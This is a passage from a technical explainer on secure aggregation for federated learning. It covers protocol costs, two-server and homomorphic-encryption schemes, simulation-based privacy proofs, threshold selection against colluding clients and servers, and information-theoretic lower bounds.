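- Each masked entry needs 26 bits instead of 16, which adds 1.31 megabytes.
- The keys and shares, at 32 bytes each, add 0.23 megabytes.

Most of the increase therefore comes from modular arithmetic. With more clients, the keys and shares account for most of it. For 16,384 clients and updates of the same length, the factor is 3.62, but it falls to 1.98 when the updates are 16 times as long.

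The server's work depends heavily on dropouts. For each client that uploaded, it has to regenerate one self-mask. For each client that disappeared after sharing its keys, it has to regenerate a full-length mask for every surviving client. If d clients disappear, this adds up to (n − d) + d(n − d) masks. The number explains nearly all of the difference between the server's running times for 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries:

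| Clients that disappear before uploading | Masks the server regenerates | Server's computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 4.9 seconds |
| 100 | 90,900 | 181 seconds |
| 300 | 210,700 | 414 seconds |

These times are for a single processor thread and exclude network time. In a test between separate data centres, with no deliberate dropouts, a run with 1,000 clients took the server 28 seconds on average, most of it spent sending messages and waiting for other machines.

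*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* gives measurements from 2026. It includes the 2017 protocol as a comparison, implemented in Flower, with a model of 60,034 parameters. The times below are averages per training round, and the row for 70 clients comes from a single run.

| Clients | Protocol computation per client | Server's protocol computation |
|---|---|---|
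| 10 | 0.02 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 40 | 0.10 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 70 | 0.25 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

The protocol adds little to each client's work. In the 70-client run, each client spent about 3.4 seconds per round on training and less than a tenth of that on the protocol.

Surprisingly, the server's time rose 150-fold while the number of clients rose sevenfold. No clients were made to drop out, so the server mostly had to remove only one self-mask per client, and that work should have grown about sevenfold. The most likely cause is the step that rebuilds the secrets from their shares. If the server rebuilds each secret separately, the time grows with the cube of the number of clients, which would mean a 343-fold increase. Bonawitz and colleagues avoided this by calculating the multipliers for the shares once and reusing them for every secret, so the time grows only with the square.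 Their 2017 prototype took 2 seconds of server time for 500 clients and a longer update, a quarter of the time the newer implementation needed for 70 clients.

The EEG experiments also did not test dropouts, which sharply increased the server's work in 2017. The newer server times are therefore best treated as a lower limit for that software when planning for phones.

### Sending shares to two servers

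The simplest way to avoid pairwise masks is to use two servers. Each client splits its value into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each server. Working modulo 100, client 1 could split 12 into 71 and 41, client 2 could split 7 into 26 and 81, and client 3 could split 30 into 94 and 36. The first server adds up its numbers and gets 91, and the second gets 58. Together these make 49, the sum of the three clients' values.

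If client 3 drops out before sending anything, both servers leave it out. Their totals are 97 and 22, which add to 19 modulo 100, and they don't need to rebuild any keys. The servers must agree on which clients to count. If the first server included client 3 and the second didn't, they would get 91 + 22 = 113, which reduces to a meaningless 13.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the servers' computing time fell as more clients dropped out, because there were fewer uploads to process. Computing time rose in a competing scheme that has to recover the missing clients' keys.

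The two servers must not collude. Either one alone sees only random numbers, even with help from most of the clients, but together they can add 71 and 41 to recover client 1's value, and do the same for every other client. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) state in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, a draft internet standard, that no server sees an individual value as long as at least one of the two follows the protocol honestly. In their design, clients send both shares to one server, the leader, but encrypt the second share so that only the other server, the helper, can read it.

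Two servers can also check the clients' inputs. In the draft, a client can attach a range proof, which the two servers verify together. Bonawitz and colleagues designed for a single service provider, so they had no second, independent organisation to rely on.

### Adding numbers while they are encrypted

Additively homomorphic encryption lets the server combine encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without being able to decrypt any of them. A version of ElGamal encryption does this with the same arithmetic as the Diffie-Hellman example, modulo 23 with base 5. The private key is 7, so the public key is 5^7 mod 23 = 17.

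To encrypt the value v, a client picks a random number r and sends two numbers, 5^r and 5^v × 17^r, both computed modulo 23. For the value 2 with r = 3, these are 10 and 5. For the value 4 with r = 5, they are 20 and 15. The server multiplies the first numbers together to get 16 and the second numbers together to get 6. Whoever has the private key, 7, raises 16 to that power to get 18, then divides 6 by 18 to get 8 (since 18 × 8 = 144, which is 6 modulo 23). Because 8 is 5 to the power 6, the sum is 6. Real systems use far larger numbers, and finding this exponent requires a search, which is practical only when the sums are not too large.

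The private key can decrypt each client's message as easily as the sum, so the protection depends on who holds the key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which all the clients share one private key and the server has none. The server then doesn't learn the sum unless the clients send it back. But the server holds everyone's encrypted updates and every client holds the key, so one client that colludes with the server exposes all the other clients' updates.

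Splitting the key removes that weakness. *PoCoFL* (2026) divides it among three servers that must all take part in any decryption, so two of them together cannot read an individual update. Its prototype relies on a trusted dealer to hand out the parts of the key, and that dealer could keep a copy of every part.

Alternatively, each client can hold a part of the key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues proved that, in the semi-honest model, such a scheme can protect a client even if the server colludes with all the other clients. However, every participating client has to help decrypt the sum, so one that disappears after uploading can hold up the round. The scheme therefore suits a group of hospitals with permanent connections better than it suits phones. Earlier schemes of this kind also had to add a large amount of random noise during decryption, because the results could otherwise leak information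 about the key. That noise could easily double the size of the data that clients send. Their scheme uses much less noise because it tracks the noise in each encrypted update and cancels it.

Encrypted updates can be much larger than masked ones. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) combines encryption with pairwise masks and tests the scheme on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer. With 50 clients and updates of 8,192 numbers, each client needed 0.43 seconds of computation and uploaded 787 kilobytes, about 12 times the size of the plain update. By the 2017 paper's formula, with masking alone each client would send and receive about 83 kilobytes in total, including keys and shares.

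## Prove that inputs stay private

In a full run of the protocol, the server holds the masked updates, the public keys, the encrypted shares it relayed, and the secrets it rebuilt at the end. Any of these might look harmless alone but reveal private information when combined with the others, as the late upload did. A privacy proof therefore has to cover a coalition's whole view, which consists of its inputs, its random choices and every message it received.

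### Faking the view

Cryptographers prove privacy with a simulator, an algorithm that receives only what the coalition may learn and produces a fake view from it. A protocol is private against a coalition if no efficient test can distinguish the fake views from real ones.

Suppose the three clients with the values 12, 7 and 30 use only pairwise masks. The server receives 38, 22 and 89, and is allowed to learn only the total, 49. The simulator starts from 49, draws two random numbers, say 5 and 61, and picks 83 as the third so that they add up to 49 modulo 100.

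Suppose a program extracts a fact about client 1 from the real uploads, and we run it on the fake ones. If it works equally well, the server could have worked out the fact from the total alone, because the simulator used only the total to make the fake uploads. If it works worse, the program is a test that distinguishes real views from fake ones, and the proof has ruled out such tests. So the server can't learn anything from the uploads that it couldn't learn from the total.

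*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that prior knowledge complicates a definition that simply requires the attacker to learn nothing. An eavesdropper may already know that a secret message is in English, and a server may know that client 1 is a small clinic. Comparing real and fake views accounts for this because the program has the same prior knowledge in both cases.

Formally, a test is an algorithm that reads a view and outputs 0 or 1. The probability that it outputs 1 may differ only negligibly between real and fake views, meaning that the difference eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows. This must hold for every set of inputs, even if the test knows them.

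The uploads in the fake view must also add up to the correct total, or a test could detect the fake by adding them. This is easy to ensure with semi-honest parties because they use their real inputs and follow the protocol, so there is one correct total to give the simulator.

For a plain sum, a proof only has to show that the protocol computes the right total and that a simulator can fake each coalition's view. If the result is random, the definition has to compare the real and simulated views together with every party's output. In Lindell's example, a protocol should give two parties independent random samples of their pooled data but gives both the same sample. A simulator could fake either party's view, but each party would know what the other had received.

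Trying to construct a simulator can expose real leaks. VeriFL is a secure aggregation protocol that lets clients check the server's total. In the original version, each client published a hash of its input, and these hashes could be combined into a hash of the total. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, explains that the published proof fails because the hash depends only on the input, so a simulator that lacks the input cannot produce it. A coalition could also look for a client's input by hashing every plausible value and checking for a match. A hospital's patient count between 0 and 1,000 would take at most 1,001 tries. In the repaired protocol, clients hash their masked inputs instead.

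### Masked values are random apart from their sum

The privacy proof for the 2017 protocol uses the following lemma: if every pair of clients shares a uniformly random mask, the masked values are uniformly random except that they add up to the same total as the inputs. Bonawitz and colleagues omit the lemma's proof, noting that it follows by induction on the number of clients.

Take two clients with inputs x₁ and x₂ and a random mask p, working modulo R. They upload

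y₁ = x₁ + p and y₂ = x₂ − p.

Each of the R possible masks gives a different y₁, so y₁ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to R − 1. y₂ must then be x₁ + x₂ − y₁ modulo R. If the inputs are 12 and 7 and R = 100, the possible uploads are (0, 19), (1, 18), (2, 17) and so on, and each of these 100 pairs comes from exactly one mask.

For the induction step, assume that the lemma holds for n clients and add one more. The new client shares a random mask r₁ with client 1, r₂ with client 2, and so on. Let ρ be the sum of these n masks.

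1. Treat x₁ + r₁, x₂ + r₂ and so on as the inputs of the first n clients. By assumption, the masks they share with each other make their uploads uniformly random, subject to the total x₁ + … + xₙ + ρ.
2. Since ρ is itself uniformly random, every total is equally likely. The first n uploads are therefore uniformly random with no restriction.
3. The new client uploads its input minus ρ, which is exactly the number that brings the grand total to the sum of all n + 1 inputs.

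This proves the lemma for n + 1 clients. In the three-client example, where arithmetic is modulo 100, client 3's masks change the inputs of clients 1 and 2 from 12 and 7 to 93 and 67. Client 1 then adds the mask of 45 it shares with client 2, and client 2 subtracts it, which gives uploads of 38 and 22. Adding client 3's upload of 89 gives a total of 49.

The lemma applies separately to each entry of an update. Colluding clients know the masks they share with others and can remove them, so against a coalition the lemma applies only to the honest clients.

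### From the real view to the fake one

The main theorem covers a semi-honest server that colludes with fewer than t clients. The simulator receives the colluders' inputs and the lists of clients that responded in each round. It also receives the sum of the inputs that the server counted from the other clients, unless fewer than t masked updates arrive.

Bonawitz and colleagues turn the real view into the fake one through nine small, successive changes. If no efficient test can detect any one of these changes, none can distinguish the real view from the fake one. In the table, "honest" means not in the coalition, and a client is "counted" if its masked update arrived in time and the round went ahead.

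| Step | Change | Why no efficient test notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest clients encrypt their messages to each other with random keys | Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption |
| 2 | Those messages contain zeros instead of shares | Security of the encryption |
| 3 | Colluders hold shares of 0 instead of shares of an uncounted client's self-mask seed | Shamir's scheme, with fewer than t colluders |
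| 4 | Uncounted clients use truly random self-masks | Security of the pseudorandom generator |
| 5 | Uncounted clients leave their inputs out of their uploads | A random mask hides the difference completely |
| 6 | Colluders hold shares of 0 instead of shares of a counted client's masking key | Shamir's scheme, with fewer than t colluders |
| 7 | One counted client shares random seeds with all the other counted clients | Decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption |
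| 8 | Those seeds give way to truly random masks | Security of the pseudorandom generator |
| 9 | Random numbers with the right sum replace the counted clients' inputs | The lemma |

The replacements in the table concern only honest clients. The colluders' own keys, seeds and inputs stay as they are, because a test could check them.

The proof uses each computational assumption in the same kind of argument. For example, if a test could detect that honest clients had switched to random encryption keys, someone could use it to break the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. They would take two public values and a string that is either the matching secret or random, and assign them to two honest clients as their public keys and their shared key. They would then run the rest of the protocol as usual and use the test's result to decide which kind of string they had.

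Once the keys are random, the encryption hides the messages' contents, so we can replace the shares inside them with zeros. Honest clients still send the server the correct shares in the unmasking round.

The next three changes apply to clients that the server did not count, including those whose uploads arrive late. Honest clients never release shares of such a client's self-mask seed, so the coalition has only the shares that the colluders received earlier. As long as there are fewer than t of these, shares of 0 can replace them and look exactly the same. The seed is now used only to generate the self-mask, so a truly random mask can replace the generated one. An input plus a truly random mask is just a random number, so the input can be removed. If fewer than t uploads arrive, these changes cover every honest client and the proof is complete.

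The remaining changes deal with the counted clients. The server rebuilds their self-masks, so only the pairwise masks protect their inputs. The Diffie-Hellman assumption offers no protection against someone who holds shares of the private key, so the proof replaces the colluders' shares of the masking keys before it changes the seeds.

The proof only needs to make one counted client's masks random. Each of the other counted clients then has one random mask that the coalition doesn't know, so its upload is uniformly random. The chosen client's upload is the value that brings the total to the correct sum.

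The last view in the chain no longer depends on individual honest inputs, so the simulator can produce it. Suppose client 2 colludes with the server in the three-client example, with t = 2. The simulator receives client 2's value, 7, and the sum of the other two clients' values, 42. It draws 88 at random for one of them and uses 54 for the other, since 88 + 54 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100. Then it adds the masks that the coalition will be able to remove.

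| | Client 1 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random stand-in for the input and the mask of 81 | 88 | 54 |
| Self-mask | + 15 | + 70 |
| Mask shared with client 2 | + 45 | − 60 |
| Fake upload modulo 100 | 48 | 64 |

Client 2's real upload is 74. The three uploads add up to 186, or 86 modulo 100, just as they did in the real run, and subtracting the self-masks gives 49. When the coalition removes every mask it knows, it gets 88 and 54, compared with 93 and 49 in the real run. Each pair consists of random numbers that add up to 42 modulo 100.

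The small differences in the chain add up. With 1,000 honest clients, there are 499,500 encryption keys to replace, one for each pair. If a test can detect each replacement with an advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it can detect all of them together with an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁸¹. The keys have to be long enough to allow for this increase.

The simulator also needs the list of dropouts in advance. This is reasonable for a semi-honest server, but a malicious one could decide whom to declare missing after seeing the masked updates, when the simulator has already produced fake ones. For that case, Bonawitz and colleagues use the random oracle model, which treats a function as perfectly random and lets the simulator set some of the function's outputs later to fit the fake updates.

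### Why the proof fails at t colluders

The two changes that give colluders shares of 0 work only with fewer than t colluders. In the earlier secret-sharing example, any two people could rebuild the secret 42, and the first two shares were 47 and 52. A fake sharing of 0 with slope 47 has the shares 47 and 94. A colluder with only the first share sees 47 either way. Two colluders with both shares can compute 2 × 47 − 52 = 42 from the real shares and 2 × 47 − 94 = 0 from the fake ones, so they can always tell them apart.

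The failure reflects a real attack. Suppose ten clients use a threshold of four, and four of them collude with the server. Their shares are enough to rebuild the other six clients' private masking keys and regenerate all the pairwise masks. The server already has the self-mask seeds from the unmasking round, so the coalition can recover each of the six updates, although it should have learned only their sum.

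### Clients without the server

Any number of clients can collude without the server and learn nothing from the protocol about honest clients' inputs. An honest client's input affects only one of its messages, the masked update, which goes to the server. In that round, the server sends back only a list of the clients whose uploads arrived. The simulator can therefore run the protocol with every honest client's input set to 0, and the colluders' view has exactly the same distribution as in a real run.

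Cryptographers call this a perfect simulation. It does not depend on the Diffie-Hellman assumption or on the encryption. It holds at any threshold because even t or more colluding clients, who could rebuild everybody's secrets, have no uploads to unmask. The argument requires a private channel between each client and the server. If colluders could read the uploads off the network, they would be in the same position as a coalition that includes the server.

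### Computational and information-theoretic proofs

A perfect simulation gives an information-theoretic guarantee, which holds even against unlimited computing power. The theorem for a coalition with the server gives only a computational guarantee, because five of the nine changes in its proof rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The other four leave the view's distribution exactly the same: the two with fake shares, the removal of the uncounted inputs, and the final use of the lemma.

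Some protocols aim for the stronger guarantee throughout. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Cyclic User Association*, write the condition as

I(X₁, …, X_K ; W₁, …, W_K | W₁ + … + W_K) = 0,

where W₁ to W_K are the inputs of K clients and X₁ to X_K are their messages to the server. The symbol I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one set of values reveals about another. The condition means that to someone who already knows the sum, the messages reveal nothing further about the inputs.

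Truly random masks meet this condition, but masks generated from short seeds do not. Claude Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. An update with a million 26-bit entries would need 26 million random bits, but a seed has only 256. An attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the private keys from the public ones, regenerate every mask and read each update.

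Perfect secrecy takes a lot of resources because the clients need so many random bits. According to Zhang and colleagues, schemes whose masks cancel in a single round of uploads need a trusted third party to hand out the keys, while schemes with independent keys need extra communication to remove the masks. For most uses, a computational guarantee is the better choice. But a semi-honest server can store the uploads, so the assumptions behind that guarantee have to hold for as long as the data is sensitive.

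### A test for privacy arguments

Four questions are enough for a first check of a paper's privacy argument:

- **Does it name the coalition?** *Armadillo* (2025) considers a server that follows the protocol but shares its view with a fixed fraction of the clients and of the decryptors, the parties that help it unmask the sum. Those clients and decryptors may break the rules.
- **Does it name the output?** In *TAPAS* (2026), a scheme with two servers, the guarantee covers the sum over the clients that neither collude nor drop out.
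- **Is there a simulator that receives only that output?** The one in *TAPAS* starts from the sum and produces fake encrypted updates that add up to it.
- **Are the masks new in every round?** The clients don't have to set up new secrets each time. In *Flamingo* (2023), they do so once and derive a new random mask from them for every sum. The proof in *Armadillo* relies on an identifier that is different for every aggregation.

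The test shows a gap in the less formal argument of *SecFD-FL* (Rashid, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't discuss clients that collude with the server. In the paper, five clients train a model to forecast demand for electric vehicle charging and protect their updates with pairwise masks. The only attacker is an honest-but-curious server.

The output is a weighted sum of the clients' models, but before training the server also receives a summary from each client of how strongly its data varies at different frequencies. The server uses these summaries to calculate the weights. Rashid and colleagues argue that this protects privacy because the summaries reveal no individual readings. But each summary depends only on that client's own data, so a simulator that receives only the weighted sum could not produce it. A correct guarantee would have to include these summaries as part of the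 output.

Their argument does not use a simulator. They calculate that each update is about two millionths the size of its mask, and they report a failed attack that tried to recover one client's data by fitting invented data to a gradient. Masking reduced the correlation between the recovered and true data from 0.69 to 0.09 on one dataset and from 0.63 to 0.04 on another. This is good evidence that masking protects a single upload from this particular attack.

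The masks may repeat across rounds. The clients agree on their seeds only once, the formula for the masks has no round number, and the paper does not specify whether the generator continues where it stopped or restarts from the same seed. If it restarts, the server can learn how a client's weighted model changed between rounds, as in the earlier example of reused masks. Because the server also knows the weights and the global models it sent out, it can then calculate the difference between the client's two updates. The ratio of update to mask would be just as small as before, and the attack on a single upload would still fail, so neither would reveal this leak.

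A proof can look formal and still have a gap. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, which combines encryption with pairwise masks, answers the first two questions: the coalition is the server and up to n − 2 of the n clients, and the output is the sum. Its theorem states that nobody can distinguish a real run from a simulated run with random inputs. But the server can do so by adding up the uploads, because random inputs will almost always give a different total. The first step of the proof replaces all the updates with encryptions of zero, so for the values 12, 7 and 30, the server would get about 0 instead of 49.

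The proof also makes its changes in the wrong order. Each client uses its secret key to compute a value that helps the server decrypt the sum, then masks that value and sends it. The proof replaces the encrypted updates before it replaces these masks, but the encryption is secure only if nothing else reveals the key. Bonawitz and colleagues avoided the same mistake by removing the key shares before using the Diffie-Hellman assumption. The protocol may still be private, but a sound proof would have to give the simulator the sum and replace the masks before the encrypted updates.

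As in SecFD-FL, the masks may repeat from round to round, because the clients set up their keys once and the mask formula has no round number. Adding the two parts of a client's upload gives its update plus its mask and a little noise, so repeated masks would expose changes in the update between rounds despite the encryption. Both schemes could prevent this by feeding the round number into the generator along with the seed.

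## Count the colluders and set the threshold

Secret sharing lets the server finish a sum after clients drop out, but it also lets a smaller coalition break the protocol. With pairwise masks alone, the server would need help from all the other clients to unmask one client's upload, and a coalition that large could work out the value from the total anyway. With secret sharing, the server needs shares from only t clients, where t is the threshold. With 100 clients and a threshold of 51, the number of clients that must collude with the server to read every update falls from 99 to 51.

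### Two limits on the threshold

Dropouts set the upper limit on the threshold t. The server needs t clients in the unmasking round, so if d of the n clients may drop out before then, t can be at most n − d. Collusion sets the lower limit, because the privacy proof requires t to be larger than the number of colluders, c. Together, these limits mean that c + d can be at most n − 1, so each extra dropout the protocol must tolerate lowers the maximum number of colluders by one.

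Suppose 100 clients start a round and up to 30 may drop out. The threshold can be at most 70, and the proof then covers up to 69 colluders. To tolerate 49 dropouts, the designers would have to lower the threshold to 51, and the proof would cover only 50 colluders.

Against semi-honest parties, a higher threshold is always safer, so the best choice is the largest number of clients that will reliably finish. With a threshold above that number, rounds can fail. For example, if the threshold is 75 and 80 clients upload updates but only 70 stay for the unmasking round, the server can't remove the masks, and all 80 clients' training is wasted.

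### When the sum holds one honest input

A coalition can stay below the threshold and still learn a client's input. Take ten clients with a threshold of 7, and let six of them collude with the server. Three of the four honest clients drop out before uploading. The seven remaining uploads just meet the threshold, and the server gets a total of, say, 58. The colluders' own inputs add up to 41, so they subtract that from the total and learn that the last honest client's input is 17.

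Bonawitz and colleagues set no minimum number of honest inputs in their theorem for semi-honest parties, so it still holds when the server counts only one. The coalition learns only the sum of the counted honest inputs, which in this case is that single input.

The threshold does, however, guarantee at least t − c honest inputs in every sum, because the server continues only if at least t uploads arrive, and at most c of them can come from colluders. In the example, that minimum is 7 − 6 = 1. If the clients want at least k honest inputs in every sum, t has to be at least c + k. Tolerating d dropouts also requires t to be at most n − d, so c + d + k can be at most n. For the five hospitals in the earlier example, with k = 2 and one dropout, this allows at most two colluders.

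The table applies both rules to a round of 100 clients.

| Threshold | Dropouts survived | Most colluders the proof allows | Most colluders if the sum must include 20 honest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 50 | 31 |
| 70 | 30 | 69 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 89 | 70 |

The theorem by Bonawitz and colleagues for malicious parties does set a minimum of t − c honest inputs in any sum the server learns. It also requires 2t > n + c, to block the attack described earlier, in which a malicious server gives clients conflicting lists of who dropped out. Each list needs signatures from t clients. Honest clients sign only one list but colluders may sign both, so the server can gather at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures. Two lists need 2t signatures, so the attack fails when 2t is greater than n + c.

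If the server may collude with clients, the recommended threshold is just above two thirds of n. With 100 clients the threshold is 67, which allows up to 33 colluders and 33 dropouts and leaves at least 34 honest inputs in every sum. With ten clients it is 7, as in the example, but with at most three colluders, so the sum would include at least four honest inputs.

The condition c < t guarantees only one honest input in the sum, so anyone choosing a threshold should start from the number of honest inputs they want.

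### How many colluders a random cohort contains

The clients in a round are usually a small sample, or cohort, of a much larger population. Nobody knows how many of them collude, but random selection lets us estimate the risk. If 20 per cent of a large population colludes and the server picks 100 clients at random, the cohort contains 20 colluders on average.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a random sample is likely to stray from its average. The probability that the share of colluders in a cohort of n clients exceeds the share in the population by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). For 51 or more colluders, ε is 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31, and the limit is

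exp(−2 × 100 × 0.31²) = exp(−19.2),

or about 5 in a billion. So with a threshold of 51, a coalition would almost never have enough shares to rebuild the clients' secrets. Even over 1,000 rounds, the probability that it happens at least once is at most about 5 in a million. The inequality is also cautious. The exact probability for one round, from the binomial distribution, is about 5 in a trillion.

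With a threshold of 70, the sum includes at least 20 honest inputs unless the cohort contains 51 or more colluders. By the same calculation, the probability that it includes fewer than 20 honest inputs is at most 5 in a billion.

Small cohorts are much riskier. With ten clients and a threshold of 7, the probability of drawing seven or more colluders is about 1 in 1,200 per round. Over 1,000 training rounds, this would more likely than not happen at least once.

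### When colluders don't arrive by chance

The estimate assumes that colluders enter the cohort only by chance, but a server that chooses the clients itself can fill a round with them. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a population of 100,000 clients, 99 per cent of them honest. The 1,000 dishonest clients could easily outnumber the honest ones in a round, which typically involves only a few hundred clients. A server that wanted one particular client's update could select that client and fill the rest of the round with colluders.

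A semi-honest server would not manipulate client selection if the protocol required it to be random, but this deviation is small and hard for clients to detect. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) therefore assumes a "semi-malicious" server, which follows the training protocol except when it selects clients. In that model, secure aggregation works perfectly, but the server still tries to learn a victim's update.

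Colluders can also become more common in the cohort without anyone breaking a rule. Many systems prefer clients with fast phones or useful data, because this speeds up training. Jiang and colleagues point out that colluders could get chosen more often by actually having faster phones or better data. The 20 per cent in the estimate therefore has to be the colluders' share of the clients the server is likely to pick, which may be higher than their share of the whole population.

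Their solution is to let clients select themselves. Each client uses its secret key to compute a random-looking number from the round number, along with a proof that it computed the number correctly. It joins the round if the number falls below a public cutoff, and the other participants check its proof. The server can't forge a number for a colluder who didn't qualify. Two further checks are necessary:

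- **The population size.** The cutoff depends on it, and a server that understated the size would raise the cutoff and let more colluders in. Clients refuse to take part if the announced size is below a minimum they have set.
- **The keys.** A trusted registry issues the keys, so that the server can't keep generating new ones until a colluder qualifies.

The system has to select about 1.3 times as many clients as it needs to be reasonably sure of having enough, and the server removes the extra ones. A malicious server could choose to remove only honest clients. If 20 per cent of the population colludes, this raises the expected share of colluders in the cohort to at most about 26 per cent. The probability of 51 or more colluders in a cohort of 100 rises from about 5 in a trillion to about 1 in 100,000 per round. That is still small, but a long training run might include thousands of rounds.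 In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, secure selection made each round less than 10 per cent longer.

### Limits that apply to every protocol

The condition that c must be less than t applies well beyond Shamir's scheme. Information theorists calculate the minimum communication and randomness that any protocol with an information-theoretic guarantee needs.

Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, consider protocols with two rounds of messages in which at least U clients always finish and the server may collude with any T clients. They prove that secure aggregation is impossible if U ≤ T.

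If a protocol lets U clients finish the sum, U colluding clients can recover an honest client's input. They know their own keys, so they can compute the second-round messages they would send for any list of surviving clients. They choose a list of only themselves and one honest client, combine their messages with the first-round uploads, and obtain the sum for that list. Subtracting their own inputs leaves the honest client's input.

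When U is greater than T, each client has to upload at least one symbol per entry of its update in the first round and 1/(U − T) symbols per entry in the second. The earlier example update has a million 26-bit entries and takes 3.25 megabytes. If at least 70 clients finish, the second message is at least 65 kilobytes with 20 colluders and as long as the update itself with 69. With 100 clients, each client in the 2017 protocol sends about 3 kilobytes of shares in the last round, but the protocol gives only a computational guarantee.

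### More colluders need more randomness

If no clients drop out, collusion affects how much randomness is needed but not the size of the upload. In *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study N clients who create their own masks, up to T of whom collude with the server. They consider only T ≤ N − 2, because a server with N − 1 colluders can always find the last input by subtracting the colluders' inputs from the sum.

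To protect against T colluders, N clients together provably need at least N(N − 1)/(N − T) random symbols for each entry of the update, and they have to send each other at least that many. Each client uploads one masked symbol per entry, whatever T is. The 2017 pairwise masks, if they were truly random, would use N(N − 1)/2 symbols, which is the minimum when T is N − 2 but more than necessary when T is smaller.

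The saving comes from using each random number several times. In an example with five clients and two colluders, one random number z masks three entries of an update, as z, αz and α²z, where α is a public constant that differs from client to client. This mask would be weak on its own, because anyone who knew one entry of the update could work out the other two. But each client's total mask combines random numbers from all three honest clients, each with its own α, and the combination hides the three entries as well as three independent random numbers would.

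This could reduce the work of generating masks, which took most of each client's time in the 2017 prototype. With 100 clients and up to 50 colluders, each pair's mask needs to be only 1/25 as long as the update, so a client would generate about four updates' worth of masks instead of 99. But the client has to do more multiplications to stretch the masks. The scheme also requires every client to finish, so it suits a group of hospitals better than phones.

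If a trusted dealer hands out the masks instead, N − 1 random symbols are enough, however many clients collude. Li, Zhang and Caire (2025) attribute this result to Zhao and Sun in *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion*. For the three clients with the values 12, 7 and 30, the dealer could draw 45 and 81 and choose 74 as the third mask, so that the masks add up to 0 modulo 100. If client 2 colludes with the server, the coalition knows only that the other two masks add up to 19 modulo 100.

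No client can safely draw the masks for all three, because it could then collude with the server and unmask everyone. Without a dealer, the three clients need three random numbers to tolerate one colluder, one for each pair of clients. A dealer reduces the randomness needed, but everyone has to trust it, because it could collude with the server and expose every input.

### Relays, several servers, or none

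Other network arrangements change both how many colluders a protocol can tolerate and how much randomness it needs. All the results below assume a trusted dealer.

In large networks, clients often send their messages to a nearby relay, which combines them and passes the result to the server. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion*, require that a relay learn nothing about the inputs, not even their sum, even if it colludes with up to T clients. They found that the threshold is the same as without relays, so aggregation is possible only if more than T clients are certain to finish. For example, if at least eight relays always respond, each with at least nine clients that finish, then at least 72 clients finish and the protocol can tolerate up to 71 colluders.

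However, relays make each client's second message longer. With 20 colluders, it is 9/52 of the update's length in this example, compared with 1/52 if clients contact the server directly. Each relay can merge its clients' second messages into a single message of the same length as each one, so the server handles fewer messages.

In *Optimal Rate Region for Multi-server Secure Aggregation with User Collusion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each server adds up the masked inputs from its own clients and sends the result to the other servers. With U servers and V clients each, the dealer needs only U + V + T − 2 random symbols per entry, up to UV − 1. The number is small because each server receives individual uploads only from its own clients and a single combined message from each of the other servers.

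The table compares the number of random symbols per entry for 100 clients.

| Arrangement | No colluders | 20 colluders | 50 colluders | 98 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, pairwise masks as long as the update | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| One server, clients create the masks, minimum | 99 | 123.75 | 198 | 4,950 |
| One server, trusted dealer | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Ten servers with ten clients each, trusted dealer | 18 | 38 | 68 | 99 |

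The low figures for ten servers depend on the servers not colluding with each other. With no colluding clients, two servers that pooled their messages would see 20 individual uploads and eight combined ones. One combination of these 28 messages is the total, which they are allowed to know. Only 18 random symbols would hide the other 27, so the servers would learn something about the individual inputs. Anyone using such a scheme therefore has to count colluding servers as well as colluding clients.

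Without a server, clients can broadcast their masked inputs to each other, and each client computes the total itself. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that K clients can then tolerate at most K − 3 colluders, one fewer than with a server. The limit is lower because the client trying to learn the others' inputs already knows its own, whereas a server has no input. For two inputs to stay hidden, that client can have at most K − 3 helpers.

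All K clients can use the same broadcast, so each client sends only one masked symbol per entry, and K − 1 random symbols are enough for any number of colluders. Running a separate aggregation for each client would take K(K − 1) random symbols, which for 100 clients is 9,900 instead of 99. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) adds a second round of messages to handle dropouts. In its example, one of four clients drops out, and the other three exchange short messages that let each recover the sum of the remaining masks and subtract it.

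All these results treat every client alike, but a system may need to protect only some inputs against certain coalitions. Li, Zhang and Caire give an example with five clients and no server, in which only the inputs of clients 1 and 2 need protection and the largest group that might collude with a curious client is clients 2 and 5. Three random symbols per entry are then enough, instead of the usual four.

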